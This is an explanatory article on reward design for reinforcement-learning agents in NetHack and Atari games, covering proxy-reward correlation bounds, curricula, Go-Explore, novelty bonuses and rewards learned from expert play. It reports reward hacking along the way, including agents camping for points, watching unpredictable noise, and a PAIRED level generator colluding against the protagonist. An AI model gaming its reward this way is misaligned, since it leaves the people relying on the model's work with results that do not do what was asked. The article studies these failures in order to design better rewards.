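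Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) built this dependence on ordinary behaviour into a definition. They start from a reference policy, such as the way people already play, and measure the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations in which that policy puts the agent:

r = average of [(P − P̄)/σ_P] × [(T − T̄)/σ_T]

Here P and T are the proxy and true rewards for a single action, P̄ and T̄ are their averages under the reference policy, and σ_P and σ_T are their standard deviations. The correlation can be high even if the two rewards are unrelated in situations the reference policy never reaches. In this framework, reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

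Laidlaw and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the proxy return that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took a more pessimistic approach. Their method considers every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They proved that the improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

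r × Δ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Δ²)

where Δ is the gain in proxy reward and χ² measures how far the agent's pattern of states and actions has moved from the reference. All rewards are in standard deviations.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the agent has raised its proxy reward by 1. If χ² is 1.25, the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the agent achieved the same gain through much stranger behaviour, with a χ² of 5, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. The agent might still have improved, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. In tests on five problems modelled on real applications, Liu and colleagues' agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the earlier penalty.

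Neither method would be easy to use in NetHack. If the reference policy never wins, the true reward is always zero, and its correlation with the score is undefined. The guarantee also covers only agents that stay in situations the reference policy sometimes reaches. An agent that started from AutoAscend would have to leave those situations to win. Human play would be a better reference because some people win, but the agent would first need to play somewhat like them.

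### Alternatives to score

Hambro and colleagues concluded that future competitions needed a measure closer to real progress, and suggested recording achievements, as Junethack, a tournament for human players, does. BALROG instead uses the human win rates described earlier. It takes the rate for the agent's dungeon level and the rate for its experience level, and counts the higher one. The starting level counts as 0% and ascending as 100%. BALROG's designers preferred this to score because winning scores range, by their account, from a few hundred thousand points to several million.

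The measure has an upper limit, and an agent can't increase it by killing the same kind of monster forever. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* accepts it for evaluation but describes it as too sparse to serve as a reward. In early results on the benchmark, language models that are now old averaged between 0% and 1.6% progress, and the best single game ended on dungeon level 3 at experience level 4. An agent at that stage would receive almost no reward for getting better if this measure were its reward.

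Training on BALROG's measure would also encourage agents to run down the stairs, because only the higher of the two figures counts, and a weak hero on a deep level would score as well as a strong one. The measure works best when it is not used as a training target.

The 2026 article proposes returning to another of the original seven tasks, in which the agent earns 1 point for every square of the map it sees for the first time. Camping earns nothing once the agent has seen the whole level, so it has to move on. The total reward is also finite. Each level's map has 1,659 squares (21 by 79), so 50 levels offer at most about 83,000 points. An agent that kept exploring would eventually have to enter the Astral Plane, where it could ascend. The article argues that a fixed bonus for ascending would then be enough to make winning part of the best strategy, which is impossible with an unlimited reward.

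This is correct for an agent that can explore everything and still be certain of winning, and even a small bonus for winning would be enough. The size of the bonus matters if the agent might die. Suppose a thorough explorer sees 40,000 squares per game and wins 10% of the time, while a more direct player sees 25,000 and wins 20% of the time. Without discounting, the direct player has the higher return only if the bonus is more than 15,000 / 0.1 = 150,000. Because the exploration reward is finite, a large enough bonus can be chosen. But even a bonus that large has no effect on an agent that never wins, and such an agent might spend most of its time searching the corners of rooms.

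A designer could keep the score and avoid camping by treating the score as a potential function that falls to zero when the game ends, and rewarding ascension separately. In the ordinary score task, a dead hero keeps its points, so collecting them can be a goal in itself. As with other potentials, the points could not guide an agent indefinitely if the agent never won.

The evidence for counting squares is limited. The article reports that agents trained this way reached much deeper levels and didn't linger near the surface, but it describes this as a qualitative observation. The environment's original experiments from 2020 allow a direct comparison, with the same network, four different characters and a billion steps of training:

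| Character | Mean dungeon level, trained on score | Mean dungeon level, trained on new squares | Mean score, trained on score | Mean score, trained on new squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 5.4 | 5.3 | 748 | 372 |
| Tourist | 1.1 | 2.7 | 11 | 105 |
| Valkyrie | 4.8 | 5.1 | 573 | 331 |
| Wizard | 3.5 | 3.8 | 314 | 222 |

For three of the four characters, agents reached almost the same depth with either reward, although those trained on score collected considerably more points. The tourist is a very weak fighter and earned hardly any points when trained on score, so it probably had too little reward to learn from. It went deeper and scored more when rewarded for seeing new squares, which doesn't require winning a fight. None of these agents lived long enough to benefit from camping, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the reward for new squares would help a stronger agent that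 would otherwise camp.

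## Curricula and restarting from saved positions

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change what the agent practises on. A curriculum orders tasks or starting positions from easy to hard during training. For example, it can start the agent close to a win and move the starting position further away as the agent improves, whereas reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for getting closer to a win.

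In the earlier example, an agent had to pass 20 stages, and random play won once in 10²⁰ games because it passed each stage one time in 10. If the software instead starts each game just before the last stage, the agent wins about one game in 10. Once the agent can pass that stage, the software starts it one stage earlier, so it again has only one new stage to learn. If a single success were enough to learn a stage, the agent would win from the true start after roughly 200 games. Rewarding every stage would take the same number of games, but here the agent is rewarded only for winning.

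The catch is that something has to put the agent in those late positions.

### Starting near the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, took the positions from a recording of one good game. Their method works backwards:

1. A person plays the game, and the software saves its state along the way.
2. The agent starts its first training games near the end of the recording. Its reward is the ordinary game score.
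3. When at least 20% of its games score as much from that point as the person did, the software moves the starting point a little further back.
4. Training ends when the agent starts from the beginning and no longer needs the recording.

They first tested this on a cliff walk, in which one of two actions takes the agent a step forward and the other sends it over the edge. The only reward is at the end. With 20 steps to the end, an agent that starts from the beginning needs around 2²⁰ (a million) random steps to find the reward. An agent that starts at the end and works backwards needs on the order of 20², or 400. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the length of the cliff for the first agent and quadratically for the second.

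In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen started their agent one jump away from the first key, then halfway up the ladder leading to it, and so on back to the start of the room. They recorded about 15 minutes of play worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500, more than any previously published result. Unlike an agent that only copied the recording, it collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappeared after a while, which the researchers hadn't known would happen.

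Salimans and Chen got no benefit from starting at recorded positions unless they moved the starting point gradually. Moving it on a fixed timetable worked much less well than waiting for the agent to succeed before each move.

Working backwards also helps with credit assignment. Suppose the hero in a NetHack recording picks up a towel on level 3 and wears it against Medusa on level 22. The agent would first practise on Medusa's island with the towel already in its pack. By the time it started on level 3, its value function could already assign a higher value to having the towel. The agent would have some reason to pick it up, even though the win was still tens of thousands of steps away.

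But the agent rarely reaches a later position in exactly the state the demonstrator was in, so it has to apply what it learned there to similar states. This worked in Montezuma's Revenge and much less well in two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the average score fell to 10,000 when the software randomly repeated a quarter of the agent's actions. NetHack is far more random, and the agent would learn little about one dungeon's layout from a recording of another, so a designer would probably need recordings of many wins.

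### Go-Explore

Go-Explore needs no recording because the software finds good games itself. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the method, and Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues developed it further in *First return, then explore* (2020). They attribute poor exploration to two problems: detachment, where an algorithm loses track of promising places it has visited, and derailment, where it fails to get back to them because it keeps trying random actions on the way. If the way back takes 500 exact steps and the agent acts at random 1% of the time, it gets there without a random action in only about 0.7% of attempts.

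The software therefore keeps an archive of situations it has reached and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring those that seem promising.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there, in Atari games with up to 100 random actions.
4. It adds any new kind of situation to the archive, along with the actions that led there. If it has found a better route to a known one, it replaces the old route.

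Games have too many states to store, so the software groups similar ones into cells. In the basic version, it shrinks each screen and reduces the number of shades of grey, then puts screens that now look identical in the same cell.

This search produces lists of actions, which fail as soon as anything in the game changes. A second phase trains a policy with the best lists as demonstrations, using a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method. The software randomly repeats some actions during this training, so the policy learns to cope with disturbances.

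| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen cells, without restoring states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The hand-chosen cells distinguish situations by room and position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by level and keys. They raised the score about 40-fold in Montezuma's Revenge, to above the human world record of 1.2 million, and about 15-fold in Pitfall.

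A simulated robot arm provided a more direct test of returning before exploring. The arm was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a comparison agent that used the same cells but was rewarded for visiting unfamiliar ones. It never earned the task reward, even with 50 times as much experience.

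*TopoExplore* (2026) contrasts restoring a state with replaying the stored actions that led to it. Replaying works if the game always responds in the same way, but it uses up steps. If an episode lasts 30,000 steps and the way back takes 25,000, only 5,000 remain for exploring. The last row of the table shows a third option, a policy trained to travel to a given cell. It works in games with randomness and needs no saved states. Its scores were much lower than those of the version that restored states, although they were still rising when training stopped. When used for exploring, the policy also found more than four times as many new cells as random actions did.

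*First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) applies the idea to language models that solve reasoning problems. The model first writes complete attempts, then writes new continuations from the points where its predictions were least certain. Returning to those points is easy because the state is just the text written so far.

In NetHack, much would depend on what Go-Explore's cells record. If they recorded only the hero's dungeon level and position, a hero with a towel and one without would fall into the same cell. When two routes to a cell score equally, Go-Explore may keep the shorter, so it could discard the one on which the hero stopped to pick up the towel. Recording the whole inventory would avoid this but create far too many cells to explore.

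### Antithesis's search for winning games

In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis reported results from a system that plays NetHack by restoring saved states. It finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of the game's random seeds, the numbers from which NetHack generates its dungeons. When it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes.

The company's product looks for bugs by running a program repeatedly with different inputs, inside a layer of software that can rewind the program to any earlier moment. *My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) explains how the company uses this to play games. The system tries short bursts of random inputs from known positions, checks what each burst did, and records the positions that look interesting for the goal. To return to one, it loads the nearest saved state and replays the inputs from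 there. This method closely resembles the first phase of Go-Explore.

People have to tell the system what counts as interesting. One way, described in Antithesis' account of playing Zelda, is for a programmer to mark a situation that ought to occur sometimes, such as the hero reaching a certain place on the map. When the search gets there, the system uses that position as a new starting point. These markers resemble the milestones of a hand-written reward, but they determine where the search continues instead of rewarding an agent. Antithesis' *What’s the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* describes the same technique in a platform game, where the engineers found that they could ignore health and inventory. Those are harder to ignore in NetHack, as the example of Medusa shows.

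Ryan and colleagues describe the product as a way to partly specify a task and let search fill in the rest. They say capable AI agents using it can beat NetHack in 30 seconds. The success rate therefore reflects both the search and the guidance people or AI agents gave it, so it doesn't show how far the search would get alone.

Finding a winning path is also different from winning in one life. Suppose a route to victory has 100 dangerous moments, and the hero has a one-half chance of surviving each. A player with one life wins about once in 10³⁰ games. A search that can return to a position saved just before each danger needs two tries per danger on average, or about 200 in total. The chance of surviving each danger is the same, but a death sets the search back only a few seconds.

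Grieser says that "beating" a game at Antithesis normally means finding a list of inputs that leads to a win. In NetHack, such a list would be useless in another dungeon. By contrast, the language model GPT-6 Astra won in September 2026 on a public server, where it could not go back after a mistake. Kenny reports that it played a dwarvish Valkyrie and had already come close on its first attempt. Ryan and colleagues point out that earlier wins by bots and AI systems were narrow and relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. Their system is much more reliable, but it solves an easier problem.

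A researcher could use Antithesis's winning paths as demonstrations and train a policy on them backwards, starting near the win and gradually moving the start earlier. But a search that can retry every fight may send a weak hero against a dragon and keep the one attempt in a thousand that succeeds. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that in a game with randomness, even a perfect player may be unable to repeat such a lucky path. The training would need paths that a hero could survive with ordinary luck.

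### Choosing levels by what the agent can still learn

Some curricula vary the whole game instead of the starting position. In this research, a level means one complete version of a task, such as a maze with a particular layout. These curricula aim to train the agent on levels that are neither too easy nor impossible.

*PACE* (2026) describes Prioritized Level Replay, a method that stores levels the agent has played and chooses which to replay according to how wrong the agent's predictions were. When the agent correctly predicts a win or a loss, the error is small and the level rarely comes up again. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn from the level. This signal is less reliable in games of chance, because a level that depends on a coin toss will always produce errors, however well the agent has learned it.

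PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues in 2020, designs new levels. One network generates them, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gives the generator's reward as

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Both agents try to earn as much as they can, while the generator looks for levels where the gap between them is large. The numbers below are invented:

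| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents can solve it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist can solve it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Nobody could solve it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A solution exists, but neither agent has learned it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator gets no reward for impossible levels, and it has to find harder levels as the protagonist improves. But it also gets no reward for levels that would teach both agents something new. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found this problem in small grid worlds where some levels required a key. Neither agent had learned to use keys, so the generator got little reward for making levels that needed them, and the protagonist did extremely badly when tested on such levels. In ordinary grid worlds, PAIRED did about as well as training on random levels.

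If NetHack rewarded only winning, every dungeon would fall in the last row. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that when rewards are sparse, regret may also be sparse. The generator then can't learn to make levels easier and does no better than picking them at random.

According to Dharna and colleagues, PAIRED also failed in a stranger way when Dennis and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot learning to move. The generator applied forces to the robot during each episode by changing the resistance of a joint. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap in their returns, which both the generator and the antagonist were rewarded for, but it gave the protagonist no useful curriculum.

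The researchers never fully established how the generator distinguished the two agents. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was playing. The antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that the generator could recognise. This collusion is reward hacking by the generator, which was supposed to set the tasks. A generator that had to fix the whole level before either agent played could not have treated them differently in this way.

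### Sub-goals at the edge of explored territory

In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) build a curriculum without saved states or a level generator. Their method, SIERL, starts every episode from the normal beginning, sends the agent to a sub-goal at the edge of what it knows, and then sends it on to the real goal.

To find the edge, the software counts how often the agent has visited each state. A state with n visits has a familiarity of n/(n + 1), and a route's familiarity is the product of the familiarities of its states. A route through ten states with nine visits each scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 99 visits each, it scores about 0.90. The software discards sub-goals with very familiar routes, since the agent has little left to learn there. It favours remaining sub-goals that the agent has practised somewhat, can reach easily,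 and estimates are close to the final goal.

Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL in small grid worlds. In corridors that required a precise sequence of moves, SIERL learned to reach the goal in all ten training runs. In a world of four connected rooms, an agent with a novelty bonus reached the main goal more reliably, but SIERL was better at reaching arbitrary places. SIERL was notably worse at reaching the main goal in the four rooms when it chose sub-goals at random from the edge.

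Counting visits would not work directly in NetHack, where the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice. Every state would have a count of about one, so almost all of them would look like the edge. The researchers suggest replacing exact counts with estimates that treat similar states alike.

### Where the designer's knowledge goes

The evidence largely supports the objection that curricula only move hand-written knowledge from the reward to the order of tasks. Salimans and Chen needed a recording of good play, and Antithesis's search needs guidance. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore's hand-chosen settings gave positions one level behind the furthest a tenth of the usual weight, which builds in the assumption that later levels are better. SIERL was meant to avoid such rules, but its familiarity threshold and the length of its two phases still have to suit the game.

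Putting a designer's knowledge into the starting positions instead of the reward changes what happens when that knowledge is wrong. If a designer rewards a NetHack agent for reaching a useless room, the agent may learn to go there in every game. If the designer instead starts some training games in that room, the agent wastes training time but has no reason to return. A poor curriculum can still leave the agent unable to win, for instance if training never gets back to the true start and the agent learns only the end of the game.

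A curriculum also can't fix a bad reward. An agent trained on NetHack's score could start within sight of the high altar, carrying the Amulet it must offer there to win, and still learn to stay in place and collect points instead.

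## Rewards for novelty and surprise

Hand-written rewards and curricula both depend on someone knowing which parts of a game matter. A novelty bonus needs much less of that knowledge, because it rewards the agent for reaching situations it has not met before, whatever they are. The agent's own software computes the bonus, which makes it an intrinsic reward, and adds it to the reward from the game:

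r = e + βi

Here e is the game's reward, i is the bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts. Researchers usually train the agent on r but judge it by e alone. Peter Whidden's reward for unfamiliar Pokémon screens was a simple novelty bonus.

### Counting visits

The oldest method counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives a smaller reward each time it returns. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists two common formulas for this reward, 1/N and 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. The first visit earns 1 under either formula, and the hundredth earns 0.01 under 1/N and 0.1 under 1/√N.

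Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts in 2016 for games in which exact states rarely repeat. A model estimates how likely each screen is, and the software compares its estimate just before training on a screen, p, with its estimate just after, p′. The pseudo-count is

N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

If the estimate rises from 10% to 10.89%, the pseudo-count is about 10 and the bonus about 0.32. A bigger jump would mean the screen was less familiar. Because the model generalises, a screen the agent has never seen can still have a high count if it resembles many that it has seen.

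### Prediction error and random network distillation

Another approach rewards surprise. A network predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent's bonus is the size of the prediction error. The network makes larger errors in situations it has rarely trained on, so the agent gets a larger bonus for going somewhere new.

Novelty is only one cause of prediction errors. Burda and colleagues also list randomness in the game, a model too simple for what it has to predict, and training that fails to find the best model. Randomness leads to the noisy television problem. If the agent finds a television showing random noise, it can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never shrinks. The agent can then earn more reward by watching the screen forever than by exploring.

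Something similar happened in Montezuma's Revenge. The software sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent on the boundary between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next. An agent rewarded for prediction error learned to go back and forth between the rooms, and its average score was only 400.

Random network distillation (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues proposed, changes what the network has to predict:

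1. The software creates a target network with random weights that never change. This network turns any screen x into a list of numbers, f(x).
2. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers for the screens the agent sees. Its output is g(x).
3. The bonus is the squared error, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers are arbitrary, but a given screen always produces the same ones. The agent therefore gets no lasting bonus for being unable to predict which of two familiar rooms comes next. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

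RND doesn't fully solve the television problem, because random noise looks different every time and the predictor may keep making errors on it. Another option is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, since an agent makes no progress at predicting noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested such a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent began to score after about 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

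Burda and colleagues let the value of future novelty bonuses carry over into the next game when the agent died. If death ended all future bonuses, the agent might avoid a dangerous jump that leads to a new room. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when its value carried over. The researchers didn't do the same for the game's score, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

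### Novelty within one game and over all of training

A lifelong bonus compares each situation with everything the agent has seen during training, while an episodic bonus compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current game. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) credits episodic bonuses with driving performance in games that generate a new world each time. In such games, an agent may have to cross another first-level corridor to reach something new. After thousands of games, a lifelong bonus gives it almost nothing for crossing, but an episodic bonus still rewards it.

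Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined the two:

i = (1/√n) × α

where n estimates how many similar situations the agent has met in the current game, and α comes from the RND error and stays between 1 and 5. The second time the agent meets a situation in one game, it earns less than the first time, however new the situation is to training as a whole. But a place unlike anything in training can earn up to five times as much as a familiar one.

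The agent judges which situations are similar using a network trained to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. The network learns to ignore details that don't help with this prediction, such as passing pedestrians. Badia and colleagues tested this in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. An agent using plain RND avoided hitting the walls, which would have ended the game, but did not explore, because even stepping back and forth produced new colours. The agent with the learned measure of similarity explored each branch of the maze before turning back.

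*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) argues against resetting the record of what an agent has already explored. Its agents explore computer applications and are rewarded for running parts of the program's code for the first time. If code an agent had already run could count as new again, the agent could collect rewards by cycling through a few screens. An episodic bonus prevents this cycling within one game but rewards the agent for repeating the same exploration in the next.

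### How a lasting bonus changes the final policy

A lifelong bonus fades as the agent becomes familiar with the game, but an episodic bonus can be as large in the millionth game as in the first. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a lasting bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best one.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The best policy is to walk straight to the coin, but with a novelty bonus, the agent can earn more by avoiding it and visiting all the other squares.

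Suppose the bonus for visiting a square is 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that square, and the agent can visit 200 squares in a game. In the first game, the agent can earn up to 20 by avoiding the coin, far more than the coin is worth. If N counts visits over all of training, visiting the same squares earns only 0.2 once the agent has visited each one 10,000 times, so taking the coin earns more. If N resets every game, visiting the squares always earns 20, so avoiding the coin always earns more.

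Fading also removes the agent's incentive to return to a familiar place, even if there is more to find beyond it. The bonus may therefore run out before the agent has learned to use what it found. Reducing β to zero on a fixed schedule is riskier because it removes the bonus everywhere at once, including at the edge of explored territory. In the earlier experiments on Montezuma's Revenge by Forbes and colleagues, scores fell when the bonus ran out on such a schedule. The agent learned faster when the bonus started at half the usual weight and was kept, with corrections to protect the best policy.

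NetHack is varied enough to keep producing situations the agent has not seen, so even a lifelong bonus might hardly fade. It could then affect the final policy much as a fixed bonus would.

Never Give Up avoids the conflict by training 32 policies in one network, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. The policies with a high β explore, and the policy with β = 0 is trained to maximize only the game's own reward. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a single policy trained with the bonus averaged −9.4, while the β = 0 policy from the set of 32 averaged 19.6.

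In Montezuma's Revenge, Never Give Up's most exploratory policy scored higher than its β = 0 policy, which received no novelty bonus and had trouble learning from such distant rewards. Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up, uses separate networks to estimate future game reward and future bonuses. A controller chooses a policy for each episode based on the policies' recent scores, so the weight of the bonus and the discount factor can change during training.

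### Results on hard Atari games

Before RND, the best average score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal data was 3,700, from pseudo-counts. RND raised it to 8,152, above the human average. One run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. But RND never earned a positive average score in Pitfall, where rewards are even rarer. Never Give Up was the first to do so without demonstrations or hand-chosen features. Its agent crossed 14 rooms before receiving its first reward.

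Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the benchmark in the last game, Skiing. Its successor, MEME, learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that after a billion frames of Alien, MEME scored about 84,000 and Agent57 about 3,100.

The largest recent gain came from using novelty without paying it as a reward. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, describe GowU, a search that runs many copies of the game at once:

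1. Each copy plays a short burst of mostly repeated random actions.
2. The software finds the surviving copies with the highest score and, among those, picks the one with the largest RND error.
3. Copies in which the player died restart from that position. From time to time, all copies in a group do.
4. After the search, an agent trains backwards from the best games found, using only the game's own reward.

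Rewards are rare in these games, so many copies have the same score, and the search often uses novelty to choose where to continue. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty signal, exploration failed.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | −3 |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 10,400 | 8,400 |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | 18,756 |
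| BYOL-Hindsight, a prediction-error bonus designed to cope with randomness (2023) | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
| GowU (2026) | 196,312 | 101,972 |

The comparison is not entirely even. Unlike the other methods in the table, GowU needs to restore saved states during training. Agent57 played without randomly repeated actions, which makes the games easier. GowU's search used at most 600 million frames per run, but training the final policy took far more. GowU's score in Montezuma's Revenge is well below that of Go-Explore with hand-chosen cells, although the two are almost equal in Pitfall.

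In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) also train the main policy without the intrinsic reward. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns short skills that move it between regions of the game, and its main policy learns from the game's reward when to use them. The reward for a skill is the change in a slowly varying feature of the agent's situation, so going back and forth earns nothing overall. On ten hard Atari games, Wayfarer achieved the best results so far among agents that learn from a single copy of the game.

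A similar separation helped in training language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that adding a novelty bonus directly to the usual reward made the results worse. Training separate explorer models with an RND bonus raised the average score on five sets of math problems from 45.6 to 48.9. Ordinary training with four times as many steps reached only 47.3.

### Does novelty lead towards winning?

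Novelty bonuses help only if unfamiliar situations tend to lie on the way to winning. In many games they do, because a player who makes progress sees new rooms, while one who dies replays the familiar opening. One RND agent that received no reward for points found 21 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Never Give Up agents trained without the game's reward beat the human average across five ordinary Atari games.

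The same experiments also show where the premise fails. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were dangerous and hard to reach. The agent also rarely learned to save keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the player must keep two keys for the last two doors. Opening a nearby door earned an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving the key was too small to outweigh it.

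*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that agents rewarded for unfamiliar screens often learned only a single route to one highly rewarding event, such as entering a new map. To find other routes, the researchers had to repeat the training with the screens from earlier runs already in memory.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) tests the premise mathematically. In its example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping a display on. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, which responds to button presses with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the probabilities of the display's outputs, so watching it teaches the agent nothing about the machine.

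They proved that an agent maximising a prediction-error bonus skips the inspection at any discount factor below 1, and that an agent maximising a count-based bonus skips it over 64 or more steps. If the agent keeps the display and presses buttons at random, it regularly sees four kinds of observation. After an inspection, it sees almost nothing but zeros. Over 10,000 steps, the 1/√N bonus would add up to about 360 with the display and 200 without it. Even a perfect learner would therefore skip the inspection, so poor training isn't the cause of the failure.

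### Novelty bonuses in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, compared several rewards in NetHack. Existing novelty bonuses helped little in maximising the game's score. They also set tasks in which the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching a particular dungeon level. Agents with RND had the best final success rate at reaching level 2, but neither they nor agents without a bonus ever succeeded at the tasks that required reaching level 3 or 4.

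Two other bonuses, E3B and NovelD, did no better than RND, so the failure was not limited to bonuses for lifelong novelty. E3B rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same game. NovelD rewards moving to a less familiar state, but only on the first visit to that state in each game.

Level 3 is not especially hard to reach, since most agents rewarded for score or new map squares in the original 2020 experiments got at least that far on average. The studies differ in other ways, but a likely explanation is that new map squares are a kind of novelty closely tied to moving through the dungeon, while RND can reward any unfamiliar observation, including many unrelated to progress.

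A bonus for new inventories could keep a NetHack agent picking items up and putting them down on the same square for longer than a game normally lasts. The game has hundreds of types of item, and even 20 different items can be carried in 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

Winning also requires actions that offer no novelty. A hero who cannot find a way off a level may have to search the same wall dozens of times for a hidden door. With a 1/√N bonus, the hundredth search would earn a tenth as much as the first. After taking the Amulet, the hero has to carry it back up through familiar levels. An episodic bonus for new places would give the agent little reason to make that journey, and the agent might earn more by exploring the remaining corners of the deepest level.

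GowU does not reward the agent for such detours, but Mhammedi and Cohan tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. In the robot tasks, the trained policies succeeded at least 95% of the time, even when objects or goals moved between trials. NetHack dungeons differ from one another far more than those trials did, and a search that favors unfamiliar screens could still spend its time rearranging the hero's inventory.

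## Rewards learned from language models and from human play

Experienced NetHack players know that finding a staircase matters more than rearranging the backpack, but a novelty bonus may reward both equally. Recordings of human games contain some of this knowledge, as do the guides and forum posts that language models learn from. Researchers have used both sources to produce rewards without deciding by hand what each event is worth.

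### Progress learned from expert games

In an expert's game, later positions tend to be better than earlier ones, because the hero is deeper in the dungeon, more experienced and better equipped. Bruce and colleagues used this regularity in a method called Explore Like Experts (ELE):

1. The software picks two moments from the same expert game, at steps i and j, up to 10,000 steps apart.
2. A neural network sees the game at both moments and learns to predict sgn(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|), where sgn is 1 if the second moment came later and −1 if it came earlier.
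3. While the agent plays, the network compares the current screen with the one from eight steps before. The software converts the prediction back into a number of steps, multiplies it by 0.01 and adds it to the task reward.

The logarithm keeps very long distances from dominating the training. Mistaking 10 steps for 20 counts about as much as mistaking 1,000 for 2,000.

If the agent goes down a staircase and the network estimates that an expert would take 40 steps to make that much progress, the agent receives a reward of 0.4. If it goes back to a position that looks like an earlier stage of the game, its reward is negative.

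ELE doesn't guarantee that adding its reward leaves the best strategy unchanged. With an undiscounted potential function, walking in a loop earns nothing overall. The same would be true of ELE if every prediction were the difference between two points on a single timeline, but nothing forces the network to be consistent in this way. A hero that dies also keeps the reward for its progress.

The recordings came from a public server and don't include the players' keystrokes, so an agent couldn't copy the actions directly. Bruce and colleagues used 16,478 sessions by the ten players with the highest Z-scores, the ranking that favours wins with many different roles. Adding the next 90 players tripled the amount of play but made the agent worse at finding the Oracle. The top ten players' recordings had the largest share of early play, which the tasks tested.

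The researchers also had to hide the game's turn counter from the network. When the counter was in the network's input, the network relied almost entirely on it, and the agent explored poorly because even random key presses make the counter rise. Less obvious signs of elapsed time would be harder to remove, such as the hero's hunger, which grows as time passes and which a network might therefore treat as a sign of progress.

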